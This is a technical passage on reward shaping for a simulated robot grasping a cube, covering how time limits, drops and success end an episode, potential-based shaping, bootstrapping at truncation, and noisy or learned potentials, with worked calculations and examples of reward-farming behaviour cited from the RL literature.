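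## How episodes end: time limits, success and drops

Most of the totals so far assume that an episode runs forever or ends in success. Training episodes can also end at a time limit, and many designers end them when the robot drops the object. The kind of ending affects both what a cycle is worth and whether the potentials cancel completely.

### Farming until the deadline

In the running example without discounting, each grasp earns 1 and success earns 10. Releasing and regrasping takes 10 steps, and finishing takes 20. If 200 steps remain after the first grasp, a robot that finishes at once earns 1 + 10 = 11. A robot that regrasps 18 times uses 180 steps, then places the cube in the last 20 and earns 1 + 18 + 10 = 29. A robot that regrasps until the time limit earns 1 + 20 = 21.

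The time limit therefore caps the reward from regrasping, and the best policy, which never finished the task without a limit, now finishes it at the last possible moment. Discounting at γ = 0.99 does not change the order of the plans. Counting from just after the first grasp, regrasping 18 times and then succeeding is worth 9.25, regrasping to the end is worth 8.19, and finishing at once is worth 8.18.

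A shorter episode allows fewer cycles. If fewer than 30 steps remain after the first grasp, the robot has no time to regrasp the cube before placing it. But it also has no time to recover if it drops the cube by accident.

To farm until the deadline, the policy needs to observe the time left. A policy that observes only the cube and the gripper faces the same choice after every grasp. At γ = 0.99, the best it can do is finish at random after about one grasp in ten, for an average of about 8.6. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) give a two-state example of this problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent can wait in the first state for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 per step until the episode ends. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent can learn this if it observes the time left, but otherwise the best it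 can do is never jump.

Trained agents do exploit deadlines. In the same paper, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper was rewarded for moving forward. When its input included the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. The jump gained some distance, and the fall that would have followed did not reduce its reward because the episode ended first.

A time limit also doesn't make a farmable bonus safe to train with. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained PPO agents to cross small grids within 324 steps. One of their rewards added a bonus for every step closer to the goal, with no penalty for steps away. A round trip between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns. They calculate that repeating it forever gives a discounted return of about 2.0 at γ = 0.99, comparable to the return for reaching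 the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task. Farming would explain this, but confirming it would require a count of the back-and-forth moves.

### Ending the episode on a drop

If the episode ends as soon as the cube leaves the gripper, the grasp cycle disappears. A robot that opens its fingers loses future reward worth 8.18 and cannot earn another bonus.

The robot also never gets the chance to improve a bad grip. In the earlier example, it has caught the cube by one corner and will succeed 60 percent of the time. Carrying on is worth 4.91 at γ = 0.99. A ten-step regrasp that raised the chance to 90 percent would be worth 6.66 even without a bonus, but the rule forbids it. The robot also gets no practice at picking up a cube it has dropped, which it will need to do outside the simulator, where nothing resets the scene.

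The drop rule stops only reward cycles in which the robot drops the object. If the robot instead moves the object slightly up and down around the 2 cm lift mark, it never lets go, so it can still collect a repeatable lift bonus every two steps.

Step penalties create a different problem when a drop ends the episode, because the robot can avoid further penalties by dropping the cube. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per step and the robot needs 20 steps to attempt a placement, whether or not it succeeds. The discounted penalties for the attempt total 1.80, while a deliberate drop ends the episode after one step with a penalty of 0.10. If success is worth 8.18, the robot should drop the cube whenever its chance of success is below about 21 percent, as it will be early in training. Breyer and colleagues applied a penalty at every step, but their episodes did not end on a drop, so the robot could not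 avoid later penalties this way.

Ending on a drop makes sense when the robot could not recover. In *Learning Controlled Separation of Small Objects Between Two Fingers*, Kasolowsky and Bäuml (2026) trained a robot hand gripping a cluster of 6 mm pellets to drop some until a target of one, two or three remained. The hand cannot pick a pellet up again, so they end the episode once too few are left, because the policy would learn nothing useful from the remaining steps. The equivalent for the cube would be to end the episode when it rolls off the table and to continue when it lands within reach.

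### Ending the episode on success

Ending the episode on success also stops any level reward, which gives the robot an incentive to delay success. With a reward of 0.2 per step for holding the cube and γ = 0.99, holding it forever gives a discounted return of 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20, twice the success reward of 10.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* makes the general point that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed termination. Placing the cube now earns S, while holding it for one more step at a level reward of ℓ and then placing it earns ℓ + γS. Waiting is therefore better if ℓ exceeds (1 − γ)S, which is only 0.1 in this example. The same comparison applies at every step, so under a time limit the robot holds the cube until the last moment and then places it.

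The designer can raise the success reward above 20, similar to the concept-network paper's rule, or let the episode continue after success and give more reward per step for a placed cube than for a held one. With the second option, the robot doesn't lose reward by placing the cube. Kasolowsky and Bäuml used a reward of this second kind, giving 1 for every step on which the hand holds the right number of pellets against the front of the fingertip, so reaching that number sooner earns more. The drawback is that a successful robot spends the rest of the episode doing what it can already do, so they ended every episode after five seconds, partly to collect more varied data.

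### What remains of the potential at the end

By the telescoping formula, the shaping rewards from H steps sum to γᴴΦ(final) − Φ(start). In a finite episode, the first term acts as a bonus for ending in a state with high potential.

Suppose there is no discounting, and the robot is holding the cube aloft at Φ = 2 with time for one attempt at placing it. Success earns 10 but happens only 15 percent of the time, and every ending other than holding the cube aloft has a potential of 0, so the attempt is worth 1.5 on average. Holding the cube until the deadline earns no task reward but leaves a final potential of 2. Both plans subtract the same starting potential, so holding returns 0.5 more. The robot should attempt the placement only if its chance of success is above 20 percent, whereas without shaping it should always try.

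Discounting appears to make the leftover negligible. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential at their time limit and point out that γ³²⁴ is only about 0.04 at γ = 0.99, so the term barely changes the return of a whole episode. That bound is measured from the start, however, and the robot makes its last decisions near the end. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, derive the leftover as seen from any step t:

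γᴴ⁻ᵗΦ(final) − Φ(sₜ).

Twenty steps before the deadline, the final potential of 2 is worth 1.64, and a 15 percent chance of earning 10 at the deadline is worth 1.23. Discounting reduces both by the same factor, so holding is still worth more than trying for the 10.

Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the leftover does no harm in some cases. If the task is to reach a goal, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that reach it within the time limit. The theorem does not cover the cube example, because that robot succeeds only 15 percent of the time.

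For other tasks, they show that a long enough episode preserves the best policy. The required length depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies:

H > log_γ [gap / (Φ_max + R_max/(1 − γ))].

Suppose Φ_max is 2, the largest reward on one step is 10, and the second-best policy wastes one step, which lowers its return by 0.082. At γ = 0.99, the formula then gives an episode length of about 940 steps. This length is enough even in the worst case, so a shorter episode may well be enough in practice, but Breyer and colleagues allowed only 150 steps.

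### Grześ's rule

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) removes the leftover by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops. In the paper's counterexample, one end state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first earns 100 + 10γ and entering the second earns 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the end state with no reward for any γ above about 0.10. With both potentials set to zero, it prefers the reward of 100.

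Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead of the last potential. The remaining rewards then sum to γᴴ⁻¹Φ(s_H₋₁) − Φ(start), where s_H₋₁ is the second-last state, so the agent has just as much reason to choose that state for its potential as it previously had with the last state.

Under this rule, when the robot places the cube from a state with Φ = 2, the last shaping reward is γ × 0 − 2 = −2, and the step earns 8 in total instead of 10. On a plot of shaping rewards, every success therefore ends with what looks like a penalty, but the last step is only taking back the reward of about 2 that the robot earned for grasping and lifting. A drop that ends the episode from the same height also gives −2, so the shaping reward favours neither ending, and only the task reward of 10 makes success worth more than a drop.

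To avoid the final shaping reward of −2, a designer might give the placed cube a potential of 2 as well. The final shaping reward is then −0.02, and success is in effect worth 11.98. If success is the only ending with a potential above zero, this is the same as raising the success reward. But if the episode also ends when a cube jams above the tray, and the jammed cube keeps its potential of 2, that failure earns 1.98.

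Grześ shows that without discounting, the end states can have any constant potential, not just zero, as long as they all have the same one. With discounting, a constant c received after T steps is worth γᵀc, so a positive constant favours ending sooner, whether by success or failure, and a negative one favours ending later.

With negative potentials, the rule gives a positive reward for every ending, even a bad one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this on LavaCrossing, where the agent has to pass through a single gap in a line of lava and dies if it misses. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway along, a step into the lava gives a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Dying is never the best plan, because the shaping rewards have the same discounted sum in both kinds of episode. Yet with straight-line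 distance as the potential, more than twice as many agents' episodes ended in lava during early training. A cube task with a negative potential that ended on every drop would cause the same problem for a new learner, because letting go would earn more at that moment than carrying on.

### When the deadline is part of the task

Some time limits are part of the task. A robot on a packing line may have ten seconds before the next box arrives, and a cube placed after that doesn't count. Grześ's rule applies to such an ending as it does to success. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, write the result as a time-dependent potential that equals Φ(s) on every step except the last, where it is 0. In a 200-step episode, a cube held in the same place in the air has a potential of 2 after 199 steps and 0 after 200.

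If the learner cannot observe the time remaining, it therefore loses 0.02 on most steps of holding still and 2 on the step when time runs out, and nothing it observes explains the larger loss. Accurate value estimates would remove the difference between running out of time and continuing to hold, because the small losses from holding on also add up to 2. Until the learner has such estimates, the state in which time ran out looks unusually bad, or unusually good if the potential is negative.

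This probably explains why the learner in some of Müller and Kudenko's grid runs kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time. They also set the potential to zero at a time limit. Because they had lowered all other potentials by 20, reaching the limit produced a reward, which the learner may have attributed to the place instead of the time limit.

The task reward causes a more lasting problem. With a real deadline, a held cube that is 20 steps from the tray is worth 8.18 if 50 steps remain and nothing if 10 remain. A learner that can't observe the time left gives both situations the same estimate, an average that depends on how often its current policy runs out of time there. Pardo and colleagues show this on a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 per move and only three steps per episode. The agent that couldn't observe the time left always headed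 for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time, while the agent that could observe it stayed still in those cases and avoided the penalty.

The remedy is to add the time left to the policy's input. Pardo and colleagues added it as a single number scaled between −1 and 1, and compared PPO with and without it on 19 standard control tasks. It improved performance and stability on several of them, most of all when rewards were not discounted. In that setting, the Hopper without the time input sometimes learned to loiter, standing still to collect its bonus for staying upright.

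### When the deadline exists only for training

More often, the designer sets a time limit so that the robot restarts frequently and sees varied situations. If the limit ends an episode at step 200 with the cube in the gripper, the cube could still have reached the tray later. This ending is a truncation, so the learner should estimate the reward that would have followed instead of treating it as zero.

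*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias from ignoring the reward that would come after the time limit, and removes it by running episodes past that limit until the remaining discounted reward is small. For a level reward of 0.2 per step at γ = 0.99, the remainder falls below 0.1 only after 528 extra steps.

Bootstrapping does the same job without extra steps. Suppose the clock stops an episode after H steps in state s_H. Let G be the discounted task reward up to that point and V the true value of a state in the task without a time limit. The full return is

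G + γᴴV(s_H).

A learner trained with shaping doesn't estimate V. As shown earlier, shaping subtracts the potential from every state's value, so the learner estimates V − Φ. If the program computes the last shaping reward with the ordinary potential of s_H and then bootstraps, the total is

G + [γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)] + γᴴ[V(s_H) − Φ(s_H)] = G + γᴴV(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

The leftover potential cancels against the potential inside the estimate, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, as in an endless episode. The final potential has to keep its value here, because setting it to zero would leave the potential inside the estimate uncancelled.

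The literature's differing advice on the final potential is therefore consistent. Grześ's proof compares the observed rewards of finite episodes, with no value estimate added at the end, so the final potential has to be zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the potential at the time limit and state that shaping leaves PPO's errors unchanged only if the learner bootstraps correctly there. They add that the errors match only approximately when the program also rescales rewards during training, as theirs does.

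The two choices have to go together. Suppose the robot is holding the cube in the air at Φ = 2 when the time limit is reached, and the true value of that state without a deadline is 8, so the shaped estimate is 8 − 2 = 6. The table gives the value a one-step learner would compute for the last step at γ = 0.99.

| Final potential | Bootstrap? | Computed value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept at 2 | yes | −0.02 + 5.94 = 5.92 | Correct for a training limit |
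| Set to 0 | no | −2 | Correct for a real deadline |
| Kept at 2 | no | −0.02 | Too high by 1.98 for a real deadline |
| Set to 0 | yes | −2 + 5.94 = 3.94 | Too low by 1.98 for a training limit |

The third row is the leftover that made holding the cube better than trying to place it. The fourth row has the opposite effect. It subtracts the potential twice, so ending the episode with the cube in the air looks worse than ending it with the cube on the table. The robot could avoid part of this penalty by putting the cube down before time runs out.

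In code, the program needs to know which kind of ending has occurred:

```
ended = success or cube_off_table          # termination
# reaching the training time limit does not set ended

next_phi   = 0 if ended else potential(next_s)
next_value = 0 if ended else V(next_s)
reward = task_reward + gamma * next_phi - potential(s)
target = reward + gamma * next_value
```

For a real deadline, `ended` should also become true when time runs out, and the policy needs the time left as an input. In either case, `next_s` has to be the last state of the old episode. Many simulators reset at the end of an episode and return the first state of the new one. If the cube starts on the table with a potential of 0, using that state as `next_s` unintentionally sets the final potential to 0.

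*rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast GPU routines for this part of reinforcement learning, uses a value of zero after a termination and a supplied estimate after a truncation. It treats the end of a data batch as a third case. PPO collects a fixed number of steps between updates, so a batch often stops in the middle of an episode. The episode hasn't ended there, so the learner still needs the ordinary potential and an estimate of what follows.

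The evidence for bootstrapping at time limits comes mostly from tasks without shaping, but one of them resembles manipulation. In a simulation by Pardo and colleagues, a ball pushes a cube to a target, earns a reward of 1 and then gets a new target, indefinitely. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at the limit reached far more targets than the standard agent, which treated each limit as the end of the task. Bootstrapping also let a Hopper agent trained on 200-step episodes learn to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Treating time limits as the end of the task did more harm when a learner reused old experience. On a grid task, bootstrapping made such learning much faster and almost insensitive to how much experience the learner stored.

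Bootstrapping depends on the accuracy of the estimate at the cut-off. If every episode starts with the hand far from the cube and stops before the robot can reach the tray, the training data contain no successes to inform that estimate. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states for this reason. For the cube task, some episodes could begin with the cube already in the gripper.

### Keeping the final potential on purpose

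Grześ's rule has a drawback when successes are rare. Without discounting, and with a starting potential of zero, every failed episode has a shaped return of zero, whether the robot never touched the cube or held it just above the tray. If the final potential is kept, an episode that ends with the cube on the table returns 0, one that ends with a grasp returns 1, and one that ends with the cube in the air returns 2. A learner that compares whole episodes can then tell which failures came closest to success.

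In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues argue for keeping the final potential because, under the zero rule, shaping gives no lasting push towards the goal. This fits Wiewiora's result that a potential acts like an initial guess, which a long run of failures can overwrite. Cipollone and colleagues get their potentials by solving a simpler version of the task, such as one that uses a map showing only rooms and doors.

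They accept that the kept potential can change the best policy, so they train two learners on the same experience. The first receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the second receives only the task reward and supplies the final policy. For the cube, the first learner might learn to hold it aloft until the deadline, but the second would still learn from any placements that occur. They prove that the second learner converges to the best policy, provided that the first continues to try every action occasionally and the algorithm can learn from actions chosen by another policy. Q-learning can learn from such actions, but standard PPO cannot.

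Canonaco and colleagues object that the second learner doubles the computation. On one of the navigation tasks used by Cipollone and colleagues, a single Q-learner that kept the final potential did better than the two learners together. The agent in that task can reliably reach the goal within the time limit, so the theorem about goal-reaching tasks applies and the bias does no harm. The theorem does not cover an arm that often fails, so the second learner may be worth the extra computation in that case.

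The table lists the treatment for each kind of ending when the designer wants shaping to leave the best policy unchanged.

| How the episode ends | Correct treatment | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Success completes the task | Final potential 0, no bootstrapping | Removing the last negative shaping reward because it looks like a penalty |
| Cube falls out of reach | Final potential 0, no bootstrapping | Keeping the potential the cube had in the gripper |
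| Cube falls within reach | Let the episode continue | Ending it, so that the robot never learns to regrasp |
| Real deadline | Final potential 0, no bootstrapping, time left in the policy's input | Hiding the clock from the policy |
| Time limit used only for training | Ordinary potential, bootstrap from the last state | Treating it as a termination, or setting the potential to 0 and bootstrapping anyway |
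| Data batch stops mid-episode | Ordinary potential, bootstrap from the last state | Treating the edge of the batch as an ending |

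## Potentials that are noisy, learned or changing

Potential-based shaping rewards cancel because the number added when the robot enters a state is the same number subtracted one step later. This holds in the proof because Φ is a fixed function of the state. On a real arm, Φ may come from a noisy contact sensor or a neural network that is still learning, so the two numbers can differ.

### A contact sensor that flickers

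Suppose the gripper holds the cube with a finger force close to the grasp test's 1-newton threshold, and the test result switches between on and off although nothing moves. The robot receives a re-enterable bonus of 1 at every change from off to on. If the result changes at every step, the discounted total is about 50 at γ = 0.99. The robot can therefore get as much reward by learning to hold the cube loosely as by actually opening and closing its fingers.

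In this example, the potential is 1 when the test reads on and 0 when it reads off. The table compares two programs. The first takes one reading per step and uses it twice, as "next" in that step and as "current" in the following one. The second takes a new reading for "current". The reading before step 1 is on.

| Step | Reading after the step | Raw bonus | Shaping, one reading used twice | Fresh reading before the step | Shaping, separate readings |
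|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 0 | −1 | on | −1 |
| 2 | on | 1 | 0.99 | off | 0.99 |
| 3 | off | 0 | −1 | off | 0 |
| 4 | on | 1 | 0.99 | off | 0.99 |
| Discounted total | | 1.96 | −0.04 | | 0.94 |

The total of −0.04 is the same as for four steps with a steady "on", so the flicker adds no reward. In the last column, the two readings differed once, between steps 2 and 3. The program added the potential for "on" and then subtracted the potential for "off", which gave the robot an extra 0.98, almost a whole raw bonus.

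The robot loses as much from a disagreement the other way, so random disagreements cancel on average if both readings are equally likely to be on. They might not be if the fingers squeeze hardest at the end of a movement, when the program takes the "next" reading, and relax before it takes the "current" one. If 70 percent of "next" readings and 50 percent of "current" readings are on during a light grip, the robot earns an average of 0.2 per step. A level reward above 0.1 per step was already enough to make holding the cube better than placing it for a reward of 10. With a firm grip, both readings are on and the robot gains nothing, so this fault also favours a bad grip.

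The remedy is to read once and keep the result:

```
phi = potential(read_sensors())            # once, at the start
for each step:
    act()
    next_phi = potential(read_sensors())   # the only reading this step
    reward = task_reward + gamma * next_phi - phi
    phi = next_phi                         # reuse it
```

The shaping reward still jumps by about 1 at each flicker, which makes learning noisier. Φ changes more smoothly if it is based on a belief, the robot's estimate of how probable each state is. Forbes and colleagues describe a 2016 result by Eck, Soh, Devlin and Kudenko that extends potential-based shaping to beliefs. If Φ is the estimated probability that the gripper holds the cube, one stray reading might lower it from 0.95 to 0.85 instead of from 1 to 0.

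### Progress estimated from images

Instead of a grasp test, many recent systems use a neural network that estimates from camera images how far the task has advanced. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models and distinguishes those that score a single state from those that score the change between two images.

If a model scores each image and the program uses that score as Φ, the score cancels over a cycle even when it is wrong, because the robot loses on leaving a state what it gained on arriving. If a model predicts changes directly, its predictions may not cancel. Suppose it rates moving the cube towards the tray at +0.10 and moving it back at −0.08. At γ = 0.99, each round trip then gains about 0.02, and repeating it forever gives a discounted return of 1.05, slightly more than a success reward of 1. Zhang and colleagues warn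 that errors can accumulate over a chain of pairwise judgments, though their concern is accuracy, not farming.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, start from predicted changes but turn them into a single progress value between 0 and 1. Their model, trained on more than 3,400 hours of video, sees images of the start, the goal and two moments in between. It predicts a "hop" from one moment to the other. A forward hop is a fraction of the distance still to go, and a backward hop is a fraction of the distance already covered, so adding up hops can never push progress outside the range from 0 to 1. The program averages three estimates: the previous progress plus the latest hop, a hop measured from the start, and a hop measured from the goal. The average serves as Φ in

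r = success + γΦ(next) − Φ(current),

where success is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise.

They contrast this with the plain difference Φ(next) − Φ(current), the shortcut whose leftover term rewards the robot for staying where progress is high. They call the result a semantic trap, in which the robot prefers a safe, unfinished state to risking an attempt to finish. With their success reward of 1, a robot holding the cube at progress 0.8 gains on average from trying to finish only if it succeeds more than 40 percent of the time, assuming that a failure loses the cube for good.

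On three real-world tasks, the full method averaged 85.0 percent success, which fell to 41.3 percent without the policy-invariant shaping. Tan and colleagues report that the agents trained without it reached "good-enough" states and stagnated. This is loitering rather than a cycle, as the theory predicts for the shortcut. The figures are averages with no spread between training runs, but the gap is large.

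The advantage over a sparse reward is less consistent. On ten simulated tasks, the method had a success rate of 81.0 percent, against 79.9 percent for the sparse reward, though it needed fewer attempts to reach 80 percent of its final success rate (395 against 560). On eight real tasks, its success rate was 95.2 percent, against 68.0 percent for the sparse-reward baseline. That baseline used a different learning method, ConRFT, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

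Potential-based shaping also leaves the success reward unprotected, because that reward does not cancel. The program declares success when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so that the robot can train without supervision. Suppose the program relied only on accumulated hops, and the robot moved back and forth between true progress of 0.85 and 0.90. If the model estimated every forward hop correctly but put each backward hop at 2 percent instead of 5.6 percent, the estimate would gradually rise and pass 0.95 on the fifth forward movement. The robot would then receive the success reward without finishing the task.

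Averaging in correct estimates from the start and the goal would keep progress below 0.91 in this invented case. In the experiments, using accumulated hops alone lowered the success rate from 85.0 to 70.0 percent, which Tan and colleagues attribute to drift. They also offer an optional check for unfamiliar scenes, where the model may overestimate progress. With this check, the program mostly keeps the old progress value when the estimates from the start and the goal disagree. A separate test for success would still be safer. The model classified 167 of 180 recorded attempts correctly, which is good for a learned judge, but a policy could learn to exploit the remaining errors during training.

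Newer progress models differ in how they turn estimates into reward. *Grana* (2026) trains policies from recorded data and rewards each short sequence of actions with the discounted sum of changes in estimated progress, without multiplying the later estimate in each difference by γ. Adding that γ would not improve the reward because, like Zhong and Lee's graspability reward, it has no separate success term. The term left over from omitting γ is the objective, and it rewards reaching high progress soon and staying there. That works only if the model gives its highest scores only to finished tasks.

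*RARM* (2026) warns that existing progress models can give high rewards to states that look right but are physically wrong. For instance, a closed gripper in front of the cube might look like a grasp on camera. Used as a level reward, this error would reward the robot for staying there, and used as a re-enterable bonus, it would reward the robot for moving in and out of view. Used as a potential, it would reward neither behavior in the long run, although it could draw an untrained robot to the wrong place.

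A brief search found no report of a robot repeatedly collecting a learned progress reward by moving back and forth. This is weak evidence that such rewards are safe, since few of these papers count such movements.

### A potential that changes during training

A progress model may go on learning while the robot trains, or a designer may adjust the potential between updates. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this need not change the best policy. The shaping reward becomes

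F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time the robot arrived in s and t′ the time it arrived in s′. Each potential keeps the value it had on arrival, so the sum still telescopes, leaving −Φ(s₀, t₀).

Suppose the formula for the potential changes while the robot holds the cube, so that the potential for holding is 1 when the robot grasps it and 3 one step later. Grasping earns 0.99, the next step of holding earns 0.99 × 3 − 1 = 1.97, and releasing earns −3. The discounted sum of these rewards is zero. If the program instead recalculates the current potential with the new formula, the holding step earns 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03 and the discounted sum is −1.98, which penalizes the robot for holding the cube during the change. A falling potential produces the opposite error, which acts as a small level reward for staying in advanced stages.

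Devlin and Kudenko tested their form with potentials that never converged. A Q-learning agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, and each time it entered a state, that state received a new random potential between 0 and 50. Across 100 repetitions, agents still learned the shortest route, even when the potentials tended to favour moving away from the goal. They learned more slowly than agents without shaping, as expected, since the potentials carried no useful information. The result contradicted the view, which Devlin and Kudenko trace to Laud, that the potential must converge before the agent can.

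A changing potential also limits Wiewiora's equivalence between a potential and initial estimates. The initial estimates can include only the potential at the start of training, whereas later changes to the potential continue to influence exploration. For a single agent, this difference affects exploration but not which policies are best.

The proof covers rewards along a trajectory as the agent experiences them. Learners that reuse stored experience combine steps from different times, which can make a cycle appear to gain reward when no such gain existed in the world. Suppose the potential for a grasp rises during training while the robot learns to drop the cube less often. Most stored releases then date from early training, when the potential was low, while stored grasps come from the whole period. If the potential averages 3 in the grasps and 2.5 in the releases, a two-step cycle appears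 to gain 0.99 × 3 − 0.99 × 2.5 = 0.495. Repeated forever, the cycle appears to return about 25, more than the success reward of 10.

Storing the two potentials with each step, which was enough when only γ changed, does not help here because the stored potentials are themselves out of date. The program should store the states or images and recalculate both potentials with the same version of Φ:

```
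shaping = gamma * potential_now(next_s) - potential_now(s)
```

All stored steps then use the same potential, as in the original proof. Recalculating is safe when the learner applies the new formula to all its data. The faulty program above instead changed the formula between two successive rewards on the same trajectory.

The learner's estimates also go out of date when the potential changes. With shaping, the learner estimates each state's value minus its potential, so if the potential for holding the cube falls from 5 to 1, the estimate for that state should rise by 4 at once. Until it does, the robot undervalues grasping by about 4 and may avoid the cube. Small, infrequent changes to Φ reduce this error. Bahrpeyma calls the relationship between the speed of such changes and the learner's stability unresolved.

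PPO is less exposed because it discards its data after each update. It still needs each state's potential either to stay fixed within a batch or to keep the value it had when the agent reached that state.

### Bonuses that depend on the past

A potential can also depend on what happened earlier in the episode, such as whether the robot has ever grasped the cube. Robo-Dopamine's progress value is of this kind, since it builds on the previous estimate and two routes to the same image can give different values. Forbes and colleagues proved in 2024 that even a potential based on the whole history leaves the best policies unchanged if, at every step t of an N-step episode, the expected value of

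γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ

does not depend on the action the agent takes at t. If the final potential is zero, only Φₜ remains, and the past has already fixed it.

They used this condition to convert ordinary bonuses. Their method gives each bonus as usual but subtracts all of them on the last step, dividing each by γ once for every step since the agent received it. The division makes each deduction equal to its bonus when both are discounted to the start of the episode, so regrasping gains nothing overall. At γ = 0.99, a grasp bonus of 1 received 179 steps before the end leads to a deduction of 6.0 on the last step. If a robot collects 18 such bonuses, ten steps apart and the last of them nine steps before the end, the total deduction is about 53. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on later actions, and a grasp bonus meets this requirement.

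In the DoorKey puzzle, the agent received a bonus for visiting less familiar states. In the setting where this bonus most often distorted the best policy, the agent converged after 1.26 million steps with a version of this method and after 6.07 million with the unconverted bonus. Its final episodes averaged 51 steps with the method and 62 with the unconverted bonus. This version subtracts the average bonus at each step so that the final correction is not always large and negative. With the method but without this subtraction, the agent never converged.

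Forbes and colleagues see an advantage in subtracting the bonuses at the end of the episode, because the agent takes longer to discover that they are worthless and keeps exploring meanwhile. For a grasp bonus, this delay is a weakness, because an untrained agent receives the reward for regrasping immediately and must connect it with a penalty that may come hundreds of steps later. By contrast, a potential based on the current grasp cancels the reward as soon as the fingers open.

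The charge also grows quickly with episode length. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 received 999 steps before the end leads to a final charge of about 22,900. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that the method never earned any task reward in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with long episodes and rare rewards, although they ran each version only once. A related method takes each bonus back after a fixed delay. With a ten-step delay, a grasp bonus of 1 would be followed by a charge of 1.11, whether or not the robot still held the cube. In the game, short delays worked best, but this method also did worse than the unconverted exploration bonus.

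*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed an earlier method for automatically converting any bonus into a potential, which the agent learns alongside the task. The method did not preserve the best policy. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues later showed that its guarantee of doing so holds only for the first action of a trajectory, and that later actions may be wrong for the original task.

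The 2025 work on action-dependent shaping drops the requirement that all actions receive the same total bonus. The learner keeps separate estimates for task reward and bonus reward, and adjusts the bonus only where it would change which action is best. If an action is worse for the task, the method lowers its bonus just enough to keep it worse overall, and if an action is at least as good, the method raises its bonus where necessary to keep it at least as good.

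In the running example, finishing at once is worth 8.18 in task reward and regrasping first is worth 7.40. The regrasp also earns a bonus worth 0.90 after discounting, so it appears better by 0.12. If the regrasp is treated as a single action, the method would reduce the bonus to just under 0.78. The robot could still receive most of the bonus, but finishing at once would be the better plan. No potential can do this, because a potential must add the same total to both plans. The method also doesn't require the episode to have a fixed end or the bonuses to be independent of later actions.

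The method needs good estimates of task value. Forbes and colleagues prove the result for accurate values and for learners that settle only on policies that small changes would not improve. If a robot has never placed the cube and estimates the task value of every action at zero, no action looks worse for the task than any other, so the method does not reduce the bonus for regrasping. Forbes and colleagues note that the estimates improve during training, and in one variant they introduce the correction gradually. In 20 runs of Montezuma's Revenge, that variant earned significantly more task reward than the exploration bonus alone. With a grasp bonus, however, a gradual start would still let the robot gain reward from the cycle early in training, when it rarely succeeds at the task and has the most to gain from repeating the cycle.

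## Other ways to stop the cycle

A designer can stop the grasp cycle without a potential function by limiting how often the robot can receive the bonus, penalizing the release, or making the return from finishing the task higher than the return from any loop. These fixes are easy to program, but each changes the return from other behaviour. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations use the running example, with a grasp bonus of 1, a success reward of 10 that comes 20 steps after the grasp, a regrasp that takes ten steps, and γ = 0.99.

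### Paying once per episode

A first-entry bonus adds at most b to the return, however often the robot regrasps. Repeating the cycle adds no reward and delays success, so the robot gets a higher return by finishing the task. All 20 of Metoyer's agents solved the key puzzle when they could earn each event's bonus only once.

The bonus still favours grasping over other methods. Suppose the robot can push the cube into a low tray in 30 steps, which is worth 7.40. If it can instead grasp the cube at step 10, the bonus makes lifting the better plan even if lifting takes 42 steps in total. The bonus also slightly favours a hasty grasp. If the current grip would succeed 60 percent of the time, spending ten more steps aligning the fingers is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success above 68 percent, compared with 66 percent without the bonus.

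The policy's input also has to include the `grasp_paid` flag, which records whether the robot has already received the bonus. Without it, if half the grasps in the training data are first grasps, the learner will estimate a bonus of 0.5 for every grasp, which is too low for the first one and too high for the rest. A skilled robot would not regrasp for 0.5, which is below its threshold of 0.86, but one that rarely succeeds might.

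In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2021) show how much an input of this kind can matter. They trained a simulated arm to stack one red block on another from camera images, using a potential-based reward. Without the current stage as an input, the arm learned poorly, even though the image showed whether it was holding a block. With two blocks on the table, it valued picking and placing similarly. Adding the stage as extra image channels greatly improved the result. A flag for past bonuses is harder to infer than the stage, because no single image shows whether a bonus has already been given.

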